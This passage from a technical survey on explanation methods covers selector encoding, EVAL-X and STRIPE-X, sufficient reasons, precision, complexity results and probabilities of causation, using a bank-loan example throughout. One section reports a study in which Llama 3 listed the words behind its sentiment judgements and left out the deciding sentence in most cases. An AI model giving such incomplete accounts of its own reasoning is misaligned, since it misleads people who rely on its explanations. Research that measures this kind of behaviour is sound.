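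If we ignore the postcode in the bank's files, hiding income for employed applicants and savings for the rest leaves only job status and one feature that the rule ignores for that applicant. Together these give no information about the decision, so the encoding selector gets the best possible score, the same as the selector that also shows employment. Puli and colleagues prove this for the noisy version of the rule, so neither test reliably favours a non-encoding explanation, even among those with the best score.

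ROAR can also punish a good explanation. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task where the class is whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A sensible explanation points to the object, so ROAR removes it and leaves a hole in the same place. The retrained classifier reads the class from the position of the hole. If M is the mask, C the class and X′ the image after the holes have been filled, the information left for the classifier is

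I(X′; C) = I(X′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | X′).

The test is meant to measure the class information in the remaining pixel values, and only the term I(X′; C | M) does this. I(M; C) is the class information in the mask. The last term, I(M; C | X′), offsets I(M; C), but it becomes zero when the mask can be recovered from the image, for example because removed pixels have a reserved colour.

Rong and colleagues therefore fill the holes in a way that makes their shape hard to recover. They concede that this cannot work perfectly in general, because a mask and an image that both depend on the class must share some information. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) report another problem with ROAR in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They often improved an explanation's score by processing it in ways that could not add information about the model, which they attribute to ROAR's tendency to score blurry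 masks higher.

### EVAL-X and the problem of small budgets

The separate network that exposed the one-pixel code is the core of EVAL-X, the test that Jethani and colleagues proposed. They train it with masks drawn by tossing a coin for each feature. Such masks are independent of the input, so the network has no code to learn, and with enough training it approximates P(Y | x_S) for every feature set S. The score of a selector is then

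EVAL-X = average of log P(Y | x_S),

where S is the set that the selector chose for the input x. The L2X objective looks almost the same, but its guesser can also use the mask.

Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for such a test. A weak detector never gives its top score to an encoding explanation, while a strong detector also ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector. Its top score is −H(Y | X), the score for showing the whole input, and a selector reaches it only if the shown values give the same probabilities for Y as the whole input does. Because the choice of set is computed from the input, it then adds no information about Y beyond the shown values.

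But people want short explanations, and a limit on size can make the top score unattainable. Suppose the bank allows one feature per applicant. A selector that always shows income scores −0.811 bits. A selector that shows income for employed applicants and savings for the rest scores log₂ 0.75 = −0.415 bits, because the value it shows always agrees with the decision and the evaluator gives that decision a probability of 0.75. No single feature ever gives the decision a higher probability. The best one-feature explanation under EVAL-X can therefore be an encoding one, so EVAL-X is not a strong detector.

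Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to prevent the selector and predictor from developing a shared code. It trains the selector against a predictor that learned from random masks. On the digits, the pixels it selected gave 86.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, and on the three synthetic datasets it selected the control-flow feature in every case. Two radiologists ranked the explanations of four methods for 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 3.57 for L2X. But when Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to a single feature, it reproduced the control-flow code on at least 80% of inputs in a simulation and on every input in a test with images. Separate training stops the predictor from learning a code, but a tight limit on the number of features still rewards the selector for leaving out the control-flow feature.

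The result also depends on whether the evaluator is scored by accuracy or by log-probabilities. Accuracy counts only whether the decision given the higher probability is correct, so the encoding selector at the bank scores 100%, the same as a complete explanation. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encoding explanations also matched the best possible score on accuracy but not on log-probabilities. This is a problem for benchmarks that use accuracy. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports deliberately encoded explanations that pass an EVAL-X accuracy cutoff.

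### Putting a price on encoding

To get a strong detector, Puli and colleagues measure the encoding directly and subtract it. Their measure is

ENCODE-METER = average of I(E_S; Y | x_S = a),

the number of bits that the event "the selector chose this set" adds about the decision once the shown values are known. It is zero exactly when the selector does not encode. The combined score is

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER,

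where α is a penalty weight.

For Ana's explanation, i = 1, the uncertainty about the decision is 0.811 bits. Also learning whether the selector chose income reduces the uncertainty to an average of 0.5 bits, since it is zero half the time and one bit the other half. The difference is 0.311 bits for this and every other explanation the selector gives. With α = 20, the selector's score falls to −0.415 − 20 × 0.311 ≈ −6.64 bits.

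| What the selector shows | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| e and i to the employed, e and s to the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e and p to the employed, e and s to the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| i to everyone | −0.811 | 0 | −0.811 |
| e to everyone | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| i to the employed, s to the rest | −0.415 | 0.311 | −6.64 |
| e to the approved, nothing to the refused | −1 | 1 | −21 |

The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector compares the scores of encoding and non-encoding selectors with −H(Y), which is −1 bit in the bank example. If a selector doesn't encode, its EVAL-X score equals the explanation's mutual information with the decision minus H(Y). Mutual information is never negative, so the selector never scores below −H(Y). If a selector encodes, its EVAL-X score is at most −H(Y | X) and its ENCODE-METER is positive, so a large enough α brings its STRIPE-X score below −H(Y).

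How large α must be depends on the selector. For the one that shows either income or savings, α = 2 is enough. But a selector that encodes only rarely, or only slightly, has a tiny ENCODE-METER value and requires a huge α. In the bank example with α = 20, a selector that leaks less than 0.05 bits could still score above the line. The theorem guarantees a suitable α for any given pair of explanations, but not a single α that works for all pairs.

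The ranking can also seem harsh. Showing employment to everyone is useless as an explanation, yet it ranks above a selector that shows each applicant one of the two features the rule used. This may be the right order for someone worried about hidden signals, but someone who just wants a useful hint might prefer the reverse.

A perfect score also doesn't mean that the features are the right ones. STRIPE-X detects signals in the mask but doesn't solve the proxy problem, so showing Ana her job and postcode still scores the same as showing her job and income.

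### Dogs, cats and film reviews

Puli and colleagues tested the scores on images built from four patches, with colours on the left and two animals on the right. If the colour is blue, the label indicates whether the top animal is a dog, and if it is red, whether the bottom one is. So colour is the control-flow feature. The published scores use natural logarithms, so they are in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), and the threshold below which a selector must be encoding is −0.69. Higher is better in every column.

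| What the selector shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that counts | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| One of two colour patches, depending on the predicted label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch whose own prediction best matches that of the whole image | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
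| Only the animal that counts | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives two of the encoding selectors the same score as the best explanation. EVAL-X ranks the best explanation first, but it ranks those two selectors above the non-encoding selector that always shows the bottom animal. STRIPE-X also ranks the best explanation first, and it correctly ranks the non-encoding selector above those two.

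The selector in the last row came closer to passing than it appears. Its scores imply an ENCODE-METER of about 0.02 nats. The labelling rule has the same structure as the bank's, so a network that recognised every animal would have measured 0.311 bits (about 0.22 nats), roughly ten times as much. With a weight of 10 instead of 20, the selector would have scored −0.64 and passed. Puli and colleagues chose 20 because it separated the encoding and non-encoding explanations they already knew about, so it is unclear how well that weight would transfer to a new problem.

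They then looked for encoding in explanations that nobody had designed to encode. They wrote 10,000 short reviews, each with one adjective for the writer's day and one for a film. A second sentence either kept the adjectives as they were or contained an instruction to swap them. They asked the language model Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and for the words that had mattered. On the five most common selections, EVAL-X was −0.497 and ENCODE-METER was 0.114, which gives a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below −0.69. Any weight on ENCODE-METER above about 1.7 would have put the score below −0.69.

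On over 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 picked the adjective that described the film and left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. In one case it picked "hollow", and when the researchers changed only the second sentence, it picked "resplendent" instead. A person reading "hollow" as the explanation would have been misled. The researchers had told the model to include all the words it had looked at, but also to use as few words as possible, which may account for some of the omissions. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so the rate may be different for newer models.

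### When the scores are estimates

EVAL-X needs a good estimate of P(Y | x_S) for each of the 2^D feature sets a selector might choose. Jethani and colleagues checked its estimates on data with 11 features by training a separate model on each of the 2,048 subsets and comparing the results with those of the single evaluator. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The evaluator's figures were lower by at most 0.027 and REAL-X still ranked first, but L2X and INVASE swapped places on one dataset. This check isn't feasible for images, which have far too many subsets.

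Even weak detection can fail when the evaluator's estimates are wrong. Puli and colleagues give an example in which two features determine the label and two others are noise. Suppose the evaluator has wrongly learned to predict "yes" when given only the first noise feature and "no" when given only the second. A selector then gets a perfect score by selecting the first noise feature for every input labeled "yes" and the second for every input labeled "no". A selector trained against an evaluator will tend to find such errors, so it seems wise to score the result with an evaluator that was not used in training.

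ENCODE-METER adds another estimate, using a classifier to predict whether the selector chose that set, first from the shown values alone and then from the values and the decision. If adding the decision improves the prediction, the selector encodes. A weak classifier can miss real encoding, as the dogs and cats example suggests, while a large α turns small errors into large penalties for selectors that don't encode.

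### Selectors with no room for a code

Another approach is to build a selector that cannot signal. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, say a selector leaks if its choice of features reveals anything extra about the label or the hidden features. They prove that a selector is free of leakage if and only if the probability of choosing a set depends only on the values in that set. This condition is stricter than the definition of encoding because it also forbids signals about hidden features that are irrelevant to the decision.

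To test whether existing methods meet this condition, they set up a problem with ten binary features and calculated the best accuracy possible without leakage for each number of features shown. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded that accuracy, so all four leaked. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten.

Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), uncovers features one step at a time. Each step can use only the values already uncovered, and it can't cover a feature again. For the bank, SUWR could uncover employment for every applicant, then income for the employed and savings for the rest. Those two features give the full bit of information about the decision, and the choice of features adds no information beyond their values.

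SUWR's selector has to choose its first feature before seeing any feature values, so that choice is either the same for every input or random. If only one feature can be shown and all combinations of values can occur, this is true of every selector that doesn't leak. Showing income for some applicants and savings for others on a one-feature budget therefore helped only because the choice of feature encoded the answer. SUWR also has to run its selector once per step, which is slow for large inputs, so Oosterhuis and colleagues let it uncover patches of nine pixels in one of their image tests. On synthetic data with a control-flow feature, SUWR always showed that feature and predicted new cases better than the four leaking methods, probably because the codes those methods learned in training work poorly on new cases.

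Ellinson and colleagues keep the joint training of L2X but change what the predictor sees in place of hidden features. Their method, Hide&Seek, replaces each feature x_j with a mixture

z_j = m_j x_j + (1 − m_j) x̂_j,

where m_j is a learned weight between 0 and 1 and x̂_j is a random replacement. No fixed value marks a gap, so the predictor can't easily tell what is missing. They argue that leakage becomes impossible if the weights are all 0 or 1 and the replacements come from the distribution of the hidden features given the shown ones, because the filled-in inputs then look just like real ones.

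That argument treats the feature set as fixed, but a selector chooses it after seeing the input. Suppose each file at the bank also records ten coin tosses. A selector keeps every head in approved files and every tail in refused ones, and fair tosses replace the rest. Approved files now have 7.5 heads on average and refused files 2.5, so a predictor that counts heads can usually tell them apart. Because the tosses are independent of each other, the replacements follow the right conditional distribution, yet the choice of which tosses to keep still encodes the decision.

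In practice, Hide&Seek draws each replacement from that feature's overall distribution, since the conditional one is hard to model. It still showed the control-flow feature at a median rate of 100% on all three synthetic datasets that had one, and the average rate stayed above 99.4% even when the features were strongly correlated. REAL-X also reached 100%, but took 76 seconds to run, compared with five for Hide&Seek. On labels generated from real credit card records, Hide&Seek beat INVASE and REAL-X in the three settings with a control-flow feature. In one simpler setting, it found only 67% of the relevant features, while INVASE found all of them. Training did not produce a code in these tests, but this does not prove that none exists.

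A third approach discourages codes by adding an attacker, as Liu and colleagues did for text rationales. If the predictor has learned from the extractor's choices that full stops mean a positive review, the attacker can mislead it by selecting full stops from negative reviews, where they are also common. Words that express praise are harder to find in negative reviews, so the attack works mostly against codes. The Merlin-Arthur game uses a hostile selector for much the same reason.

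## Sufficient feature sets and their precision

Encoding is possible because someone who sees the features can learn how the selector chooses them. Another family of definitions ignores the selector and considers one decision at a time. Under these definitions, a feature set explains a decision if the values shown are enough on their own to determine it, or nearly determine it. If a selector shows employment for approved applicants and nothing for the rest, its choice reveals the decision, but employment does not explain the approval because half of all employed applicants are refused.

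### Sufficient reasons

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, gave the strict version. A feature set S explains the decision on an input x if

f(z) = f(x) for every input z with z_S = x_S,

and no smaller part of S has the same property. They called this a prime-implicant explanation, after a term from logic. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) uses the name "sufficient reason", and other papers say "abductive explanation".

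At the bank, "every input" includes the eight off-data combinations, so Ana has exactly one sufficient reason, {e, i}. Her job and postcode are not enough, because the model would refuse an employed person with a listed postcode and a failing income. If we count only the eight real kinds of applicant, {e, p} is also a sufficient reason. The definition can therefore separate income from postcode only if we include the off-data combinations.

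Ben has two sufficient reasons, {e, i} and {i, s}. Sufficiency depends only on the model's outputs, so it doesn't determine which of the two the rule used.

To find sufficient reasons, Shih and colleagues first convert the classifier into a decision diagram, a flow chart that tests one feature at a time and merges branches that continue the same way. They then work down from the top feature. The bank's diagram starts with employment, after which the decision equals i for the employed and s for everyone else. A reason that leaves out employment must guarantee approval on both branches, so it needs i = 1 and s = 1. A reason that includes e = 1 must guarantee approval only on the employed branch, so it needs just i = 1 as well. Ana fails the savings test, so her only sufficient reason is {e, i}, while Ben has both {e, i} and {i, s}.

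One classifier guesses the party of a US congressman from 16 votes. Its diagram had 630 nodes, and finding the sufficient reasons for a decision took about 0.02 seconds. The decision for one Republican had 30 sufficient reasons, and the shortest two listed nine votes each. No decision by this classifier had a sufficient reason with fewer than nine votes.

### Precision and the distribution behind it

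Certainty is often what makes these lists so long. The usual remedy is to accept a set that nearly always fixes the decision, and to measure "nearly always" by the set's precision:

precision of S = P( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ),

where z is a random input. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, imagine a loan that takes six conditions to guarantee. Two of them, on income and debt, might leave only 2% of matching applicants with a different decision.

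Ribeiro and colleagues introduced feature sets of this kind as "anchors" in 2016, and their tool Anchor estimates the precision by sampling. In *The computational complexity of understanding binary classifier decisions* (2021), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues studied an exact version, now called a delta-relevant set, which is a feature set whose precision is at least δ. If δ = 1 and every input has nonzero probability, a minimal delta-relevant set is a sufficient reason.

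Precision depends heavily on the distribution of z. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that the features are independent and uniform, as does *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Precision is then the fraction that get the same decision among all combinations that share the shown values. Koriche and colleagues instead use a family of distributions centred on the input being explained, in which an input becomes exponentially less likely with each feature that differs. The last column below uses one member of that family, in which each hidden feature independently keeps Ana's value with probability ¾.

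| Shown for Ana | Real applicants | Independent fair bits | Close to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| e | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| s | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.563 |
| i | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.813 |
| p | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| i and s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| e and p | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| e and i | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Job and postcode together have a precision of 1 among real applicants and 0.5 if all the bits are drawn independently. Independent bits are therefore the better choice for detecting that the model ignores the postcode. A weakness of the centred distribution is that every feature set's precision, including the empty set's, gets closer to 1 as the distribution clusters more tightly around Ana.

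One could also take the probability over a finite set of records, which preserves the dependencies between features. But if Ana is the only person in the set with her exact age and salary, those two features have a precision of 1 regardless of how, or whether, the model uses them.

Precision has to be compared with the base rate, which is how often the model makes that decision overall. If a bank's model approves nine applicants in ten, an empty feature set has a precision of 0.9 for every approved applicant, so a threshold of 0.9 would accept an explanation with no features. Mutual information already accounts for the base rate.

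Izza and colleagues object to informal explanation tools because an explanation consistent with both an approved and a refused loan gives no insight into either. Taken literally, this objection rules out every set with a precision below 1, including the ones their own paper computes. I think the better defence of delta-relevant sets is that the user at least knows how often the explanation fails, provided they care about the stated distribution.

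### Adding a feature can lower precision

Ana's income has a precision of 0.75. Adding her savings lowers it to 0.5, because her savings fail and learning this makes approval less likely. For Ben, whose savings pass, adding savings raises the precision from 0.75 to 1. The original 0.75 is the average of 0.5 and 1.

Once the values in a sufficient reason fix the decision, showing more values can't change it. A simple deletion search relies on this property. It starts with all the features, tries dropping each in turn, and leaves a feature out if the rest still meet the definition. Izza and colleagues use the same search for delta-relevant sets, which lack this property, so the search can go wrong.

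With independent bits and a threshold of 0.75, a search might try to drop Ana's employment, income, savings and postcode in that order. Dropping employment leaves a precision of 0.5, so it stays, and income stays for the same reason. The search then drops savings and postcode and ends with {e, i}, although income alone would have met the threshold. Employment seemed necessary only because Ana's failing savings were still in the set when the search tried to drop it. If the search tries savings first, it ends with {i}.

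Izza and colleagues call the output of this search locally minimal, meaning that no single feature can be dropped from it. Ana's case shows that one pass doesn't guarantee this, but repeating the pass until nothing changes does. The search should have found {i}, although that set is the worse explanation because it leaves out her job.

Even a locally minimal set can contain a smaller set that meets the precision threshold. Suppose a rule reads two answers, each "low", "medium" or "high", and approves if both or neither are "high". For an applicant with two "high" answers and a threshold of 0.5, showing both gives a precision of 1, showing either one gives ⅓, and showing nothing gives 5/9, which passes. A search that drops one feature at a time stops at both answers, because removing either one fails the threshold. "Minimal" can therefore mean three things: no single feature can be removed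 (locally minimal), no group of features can be removed (subset-minimal), or no passing set anywhere has fewer features (smallest).

*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure that avoids the problem. It limits the probability that a random input both matches the shown values and gets a different decision. Adding a feature can only lower this probability, so one deletion pass is enough. But the probability is also low for any set of values that few inputs match. If each file recorded ten coin tosses, showing only the tosses would give a probability of about 0.0005, below almost any threshold, even though the tosses have nothing to do with loans.

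Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that averaging precision over all inputs also removes the problem. Showing everyone's savings as well as their income raises the average precision from 0.625 to 0.75, even though it lowers Ana's.

### How hard the search is

Finding the smallest delta-relevant set requires searching through possible sets and checking candidates, and both tasks are hard. Computing a set's exact precision requires counting the ways to fill in the hidden features that keep the decision, and 100 hidden yes-or-no features can be filled in about 10³⁰ ways. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues prove that checking a single set is hard for PP, a class of problems that includes deciding whether a logical circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, when the classifier is a general circuit, deciding whether a delta-relevant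 set of at most k features exists is complete for NP^PP, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in that class. NP^PP contains the problems that one could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a machine that solves PP problems instantly.

The inner task is much easier if an estimate is enough. With independent features, about 18,500 random completions give the precision to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many features there are. An estimate can't settle whether a set reaches the threshold δ when its precision is very close to δ. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore consider a version in which every set either reaches δ or falls short by a clear margin. Random sampling can then check each set, and the complexity drops to NP^BPP, where BPP covers problems that randomised algorithms solve quickly with a small chance of error.

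Finding a small sufficient set remains hard even with the gap. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for d features and any α > 0. Selecting all d features is already within a factor of d, so no such algorithm can guarantee much better than this trivial solution. With a finite dataset, checking a set only requires counting matching records, but Bassan and colleagues show that even then no fixed approximation factor is achievable for single decisions.

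| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| One subset-minimal sufficient reason | fast | one NP-hard check per feature |
| The smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| One subset-minimal delta-relevant set | NP-hard | at least NP-hard |
| The smallest delta-relevant set | NP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

Σ₂ᵖ, the complexity class one level above NP, covers questions of the form "is there a set of features we can fix so that the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take?"

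All of these results rule out fast exact algorithms if P ≠ NP, which is still an open question. The NP^PP result might rule them out even if P = NP, because counting could still be hard.

These hardness results also describe the worst case. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that people too readily take "NP-hard" to mean "impossible in practice". Deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied is NP-complete, yet programs routinely solve formulas with millions of variables. It therefore makes sense to test particular kinds of model before giving up on them.

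### Decision trees and naive Bayes

A decision tree makes the inner task easy, because every input follows exactly one path. To get the precision of a set, one counts the inputs on each path that match the shown values, then divides the count for paths that lead to the same decision by the total. The bank's rule is a tree with four paths. If only Ana's income is shown and the bits are independent, eight inputs match. Four follow the path for employed people with passing incomes, which leads to approval. The other four are for unemployed people, and two of them lead to approval and two to refusal. The precision is 6/8 = 0.75.

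To find the smallest set, Izza and colleagues give each feature a variable that records whether it is hidden, write the path counts in terms of these variables, and pass the problem to a general-purpose solver. They tested this on a laptop, using seven datasets and trees of 71 to 3,261 nodes. The solver took under 20 seconds per explanation on average, even for the largest tree. The deletion search took about 0.01 seconds or less, and at least 96% of its results were subset-minimal.

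The explanations shortened more on some datasets than on others. For a spam filter, the smallest sufficient reasons averaged 7.4 features, falling to 3.7 at a threshold of 95% and 2.4 at 90%. For a tree that recognises letters, the average fell only from 8.2 to 7.7 at 90%.

They also ran Anchor with its default precision target of 95%. When it drew samples uniformly, to match how they measured precision, its average precision reached the target on only one of the seven datasets. On the spam data it averaged 65%, with 28 features per explanation and about 14 minutes of computing time. Anchor also did badly with samples based on the training data, but that comparison is less fair because they still measured precision on uniform inputs.

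Naive Bayes classifiers treat the features as independent within each class, so each feature adds or subtracts a fixed number of points and the total determines the decision. Izza and colleagues use a small example classifier that predicts whether a radio listener is young from whether they like each of five stations. One listener is classified as young by a margin of 9.25 points. Changing only the answer for station 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 would reduce this margin by 6.43, 5.90, 3.23, 2.49 or 6.43 points, respectively.

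A sufficient reason has to keep the total positive even if every hidden answer changes. Hiding stations 3 and 4 could lower the total by 5.72 points, which would leave it positive. Hiding station 2 as well could lower it by 11.62, which is enough to reverse the decision, so the sufficient reason is {1, 2, 5}. Sorting the features by how much each could lower the total finds such a set almost immediately. If the precision threshold is 0.85, station 2 can also be hidden. Of the eight ways to fill in stations 2, 3 and 4, only the one that changes all three answers reverses the decision, so {1, 5} has a precision of 7/8.

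For larger models, Izza and colleagues round the points to whole numbers and build a table, one feature at a time, of how many completions reach each total. On mushroom records with 23 features, sufficient reasons averaged 10.7 features. With a threshold of 90% and a target of at most seven features, the average fell to 3.8. Precision averaged 92%, and computing took about 1.5 seconds. On a chess dataset, only 64% of explanations met the seven-feature target.

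### Neural networks

It is hard to check whether a set of features is sufficient for a neural network's decision. Verification tools such as α,β-CROWN calculate guaranteed bounds on each unit's value over a region of inputs, and can sometimes prove that the decision is the same throughout the region. Combined with the deletion search, such a tool can produce a subset-minimal sufficient reason. To keep the region manageable, researchers often let the features outside the set move only a small distance from their original values, so the guarantee holds only near the original input.

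Finding the smallest sufficient reason takes too much computation for general networks, so some researchers restrict the type of network. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of many small networks that each take one feature as input. For these models, the number of verification queries needed to find the smallest set grows only linearly. But such a model can't represent the bank's rule, in which the effect of income depends on employment.

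Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, allow each small network to take several features as input. They prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is then Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for general networks, even with a fixed limit on the number of features per small network.

A stricter condition, called strong sufficiency, avoids this problem. Normally, a hidden feature has one value, which every small network shares. Under strong sufficiency, each small network gets its own copy of the feature, and the decision must hold even if the copies have different values. This makes it possible to calculate separately how many points each small network could lose. The set meets the condition if these losses add up to no more than the model's margin. A standard optimisation program can search for the smallest such set.

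Suppose the bank's score is ei + (1 − e)s − 0.5, with approval for positive scores, and a separate component computes each product. For Ben, {i, s} is sufficient because either value of e gives a score of 0.5. But if the first component gets e = 0 and the second gets e = 1, both products are zero and the score is −0.5. So {i, s} is not strongly sufficient, whereas {e, i} is. Here the stricter condition happens to pick out the features that the rule used, but this depends on how the model is divided into components. If a single component read all three features, both sets would be strongly sufficient.

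Refaeli and colleagues tested the method on nine tabular datasets, allowing hidden features to change by up to 0.1. They compared it with two deletion searches that tried features in different orders. On census data, strongly sufficient sets contained 26% of the features on average and took 63 seconds to find, while the deletion searches kept 45% and 53% and took over half an hour. But strong sufficiency gave the smallest sets on only four of the nine datasets. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, its sets contained 51% of the features, compared with 40% for the better deletion search.

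Limiting which features could interact gave better results. If the features fall into small groups with no interactions between groups, the method finds the smallest ordinary sufficient reason. These sets were the smallest on all nine datasets. On German credit data they contained 31% of the features, compared with 66% and 55% for the deletion searches. Some of that advantage may come from the time allowed. The deletion searches averaged close to 3,600 seconds on several datasets, which suggests a one-hour limit, and a search that stops early keeps features it might have dropped.

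The small radius also affects what these numbers mean. On breast cancer data, the smallest sets averaged 1.6% of the features, so for most patients the smallest set must have been empty. For them, no change within the radius could alter the decision, which is evidence of the model's stability but doesn't explain the diagnosis. The computation required also grows quickly as features interact in larger groups. On bike-sharing data, the method solved every case when each small network took up to three features as input, but had much more trouble with four.

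## Necessary features and the probability of causation

A set of features can be sufficient for a decision without being necessary. Ben's income and savings guarantee his loan, but he would have got it even with savings too low to pass, because he has a job. Someone who wants to contest or change a decision usually cares about the features that would have changed the result if they had been different.

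### Contrastive sets

*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if they take other values while the rest stay the same. Ana has two contrastive sets, {e} and {i}. If she had no job, the bank would look at her savings, which fail its test. If she kept her job but her income failed the test, the bank would refuse her. Ben's contrastive sets are {i} and {e, s}. He would keep the loan if he lost only his job or only his savings, but not if he lost both.

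Every sufficient reason (a minimal set whose values fix the decision) shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. Ben's sufficient reasons, {e, i} and {i, s}, each share a feature with both of his contrastive sets, {i} and {e, s}. If a feature set shared nothing with some contrastive set, changing only the features in the contrastive set could reverse the decision, so the feature set would not be sufficient. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) establishes the full duality, in which the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that intersect every contrastive set, and vice versa.

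Either list therefore determines the other. Marques-Silva notes that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason if and only if it belongs to some contrastive set. Savings appear in both of Ben's lists but neither of Ana's, and the postcode appears in no one's lists.

As with sufficient reasons, the postcode drops out only because we allow inputs that don't occur in the data. Among the eight kinds of applicant that do occur, any two that differ in income also differ in postcode, so if we allow only these, Ana's contrastive set {i} becomes {i, p}.

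Finding one contrastive set takes fewer calls to a solver than finding one sufficient reason. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) therefore looks for the smallest sufficient reason of a neural network by collecting contrastive sets and then searching for the smallest set that intersects them all. This search is NP-hard, but the whole procedure is often faster than searching for the sufficient reason directly. Izza and colleagues prove a duality result for delta-relevant sets, in which the counterpart to a contrastive set is a set of features that, if changed, changes the class with probability above a given threshold.

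### Two meanings of "necessary"

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define both terms as conditional probabilities. For a passing income and an approved loan,

sufficiency = P(approve | i = 1) = 3/4,

necessity = P(i = 1 | approve) = 3/4.

Three of the four kinds of applicant with passing incomes get the loan, and three of the four kinds who get the loan have passing incomes. Watson and colleagues compare the two measures to the precision and recall of a classifier that predicts "approve" whenever i = 1. Postcode matches income in every file, so p = 1 also scores 3/4 on both.

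Judea Pearl's definitions are about what would have happened. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, set out three of them. Write Y(i = 0) for the decision the bank would make if someone set the income to 0 and left everything else alone. Then

probability of necessity (PN) = P( Y(i = 0) = refuse | i = 1, approve ),

probability of sufficiency (PS) = P( Y(i = 1) = approve | i = 0, refuse ),

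joint probability (PNS) = P( Y(i = 1) = approve and Y(i = 0) = refuse ).

To get PN, start with the three kinds of approved applicant whose incomes pass: Ana, Ben and the unemployed applicant in the fifth row. With a failing income, Ana and Ben would lose the loan, but the third would keep it because of his savings. So PN is 2/3. For PS, start with the three kinds of refused applicant whose incomes fail. A passing income would get the loan for the two with jobs but not for the one without, so PS is also 2/3. PNS is the share of all applicants whose decision follows their income in both directions. Those are the employed, so it is 1/2. The values fit an identity that links all three:

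PNS = P(i = 1, approve) × PN + P(i = 0, refuse) × PS = 3/8 × 2/3 + 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/2.

Changing the postcode never changes a decision, so all three probabilities are zero for p.

| Feature | Watson: sufficiency | Watson: necessity | Pearl: PN | Pearl: PS | Pearl: PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| p = 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s = 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
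| e = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The conditional probabilities come from the bank's records, which cannot separate income from postcode. Pearl's probabilities also use the model's outputs for inputs that are not in those records, such as a passing income with the wrong postcode.

Watson and colleagues show that their framework can reproduce Pearl's PN and PS if the probabilities are computed over suitably edited inputs instead of records. The difference between the proxy and the causal quantity therefore depends more on the source of the inputs than on the formula. They also point out that recall, which has no counterpart in Pearl's account, can be useful. For example, "employed with a passing income" guarantees approval but covers only half of all approvals, so there must be another way to get the loan. Adding "unemployed with passing savings" covers the rest.

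Watson and colleagues' algorithm, LENS, estimates the sufficiency of every candidate set from samples. It keeps each set that reaches a threshold, unless the user prefers another set that also reaches it, and reports the share of outcomes that the kept sets cover together. On 100 German credit cases with a threshold of 0.9, the Anchors method missed the threshold in 14% of cases and LENS in none. But LENS checks every subset, so it only works with a small number of features. For spam emails, the researchers reduced the text to ten components, such as the sender and the subject line.

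In one of their examples, a credit model refused a 23-year-old man. If his features could change independently, his options included getting a highly skilled job or shortening the loan. When changes spread through an assumed causal model of credit applicants, his options included turning 24, which had the lowest cost of all. The example used a threshold of zero, so none of these changes has a guaranteed minimum chance of success.

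### What has to be assumed

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Tian and Pearl explain that frequencies alone therefore don't determine PN, PS or PNS, even without confounding, where a third factor influences both the cause and the effect. Two assumptions together are enough. Exogeneity means that there is no confounding, so people with and without the feature would respond alike if given it. Monotonicity means that having the feature never prevents the outcome. PN then equals the excess risk ratio,

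( P(y | x) − P(y | x′) ) / P(y | x),

where y is the outcome, x means having the feature and x′ means lacking it. Courts have often accepted a doubled risk as showing that an exposure probably caused a disease. The ratio is then 1/2, and Tian and Pearl show that without confounding this is a lower bound on PN, so the rule is conservative.

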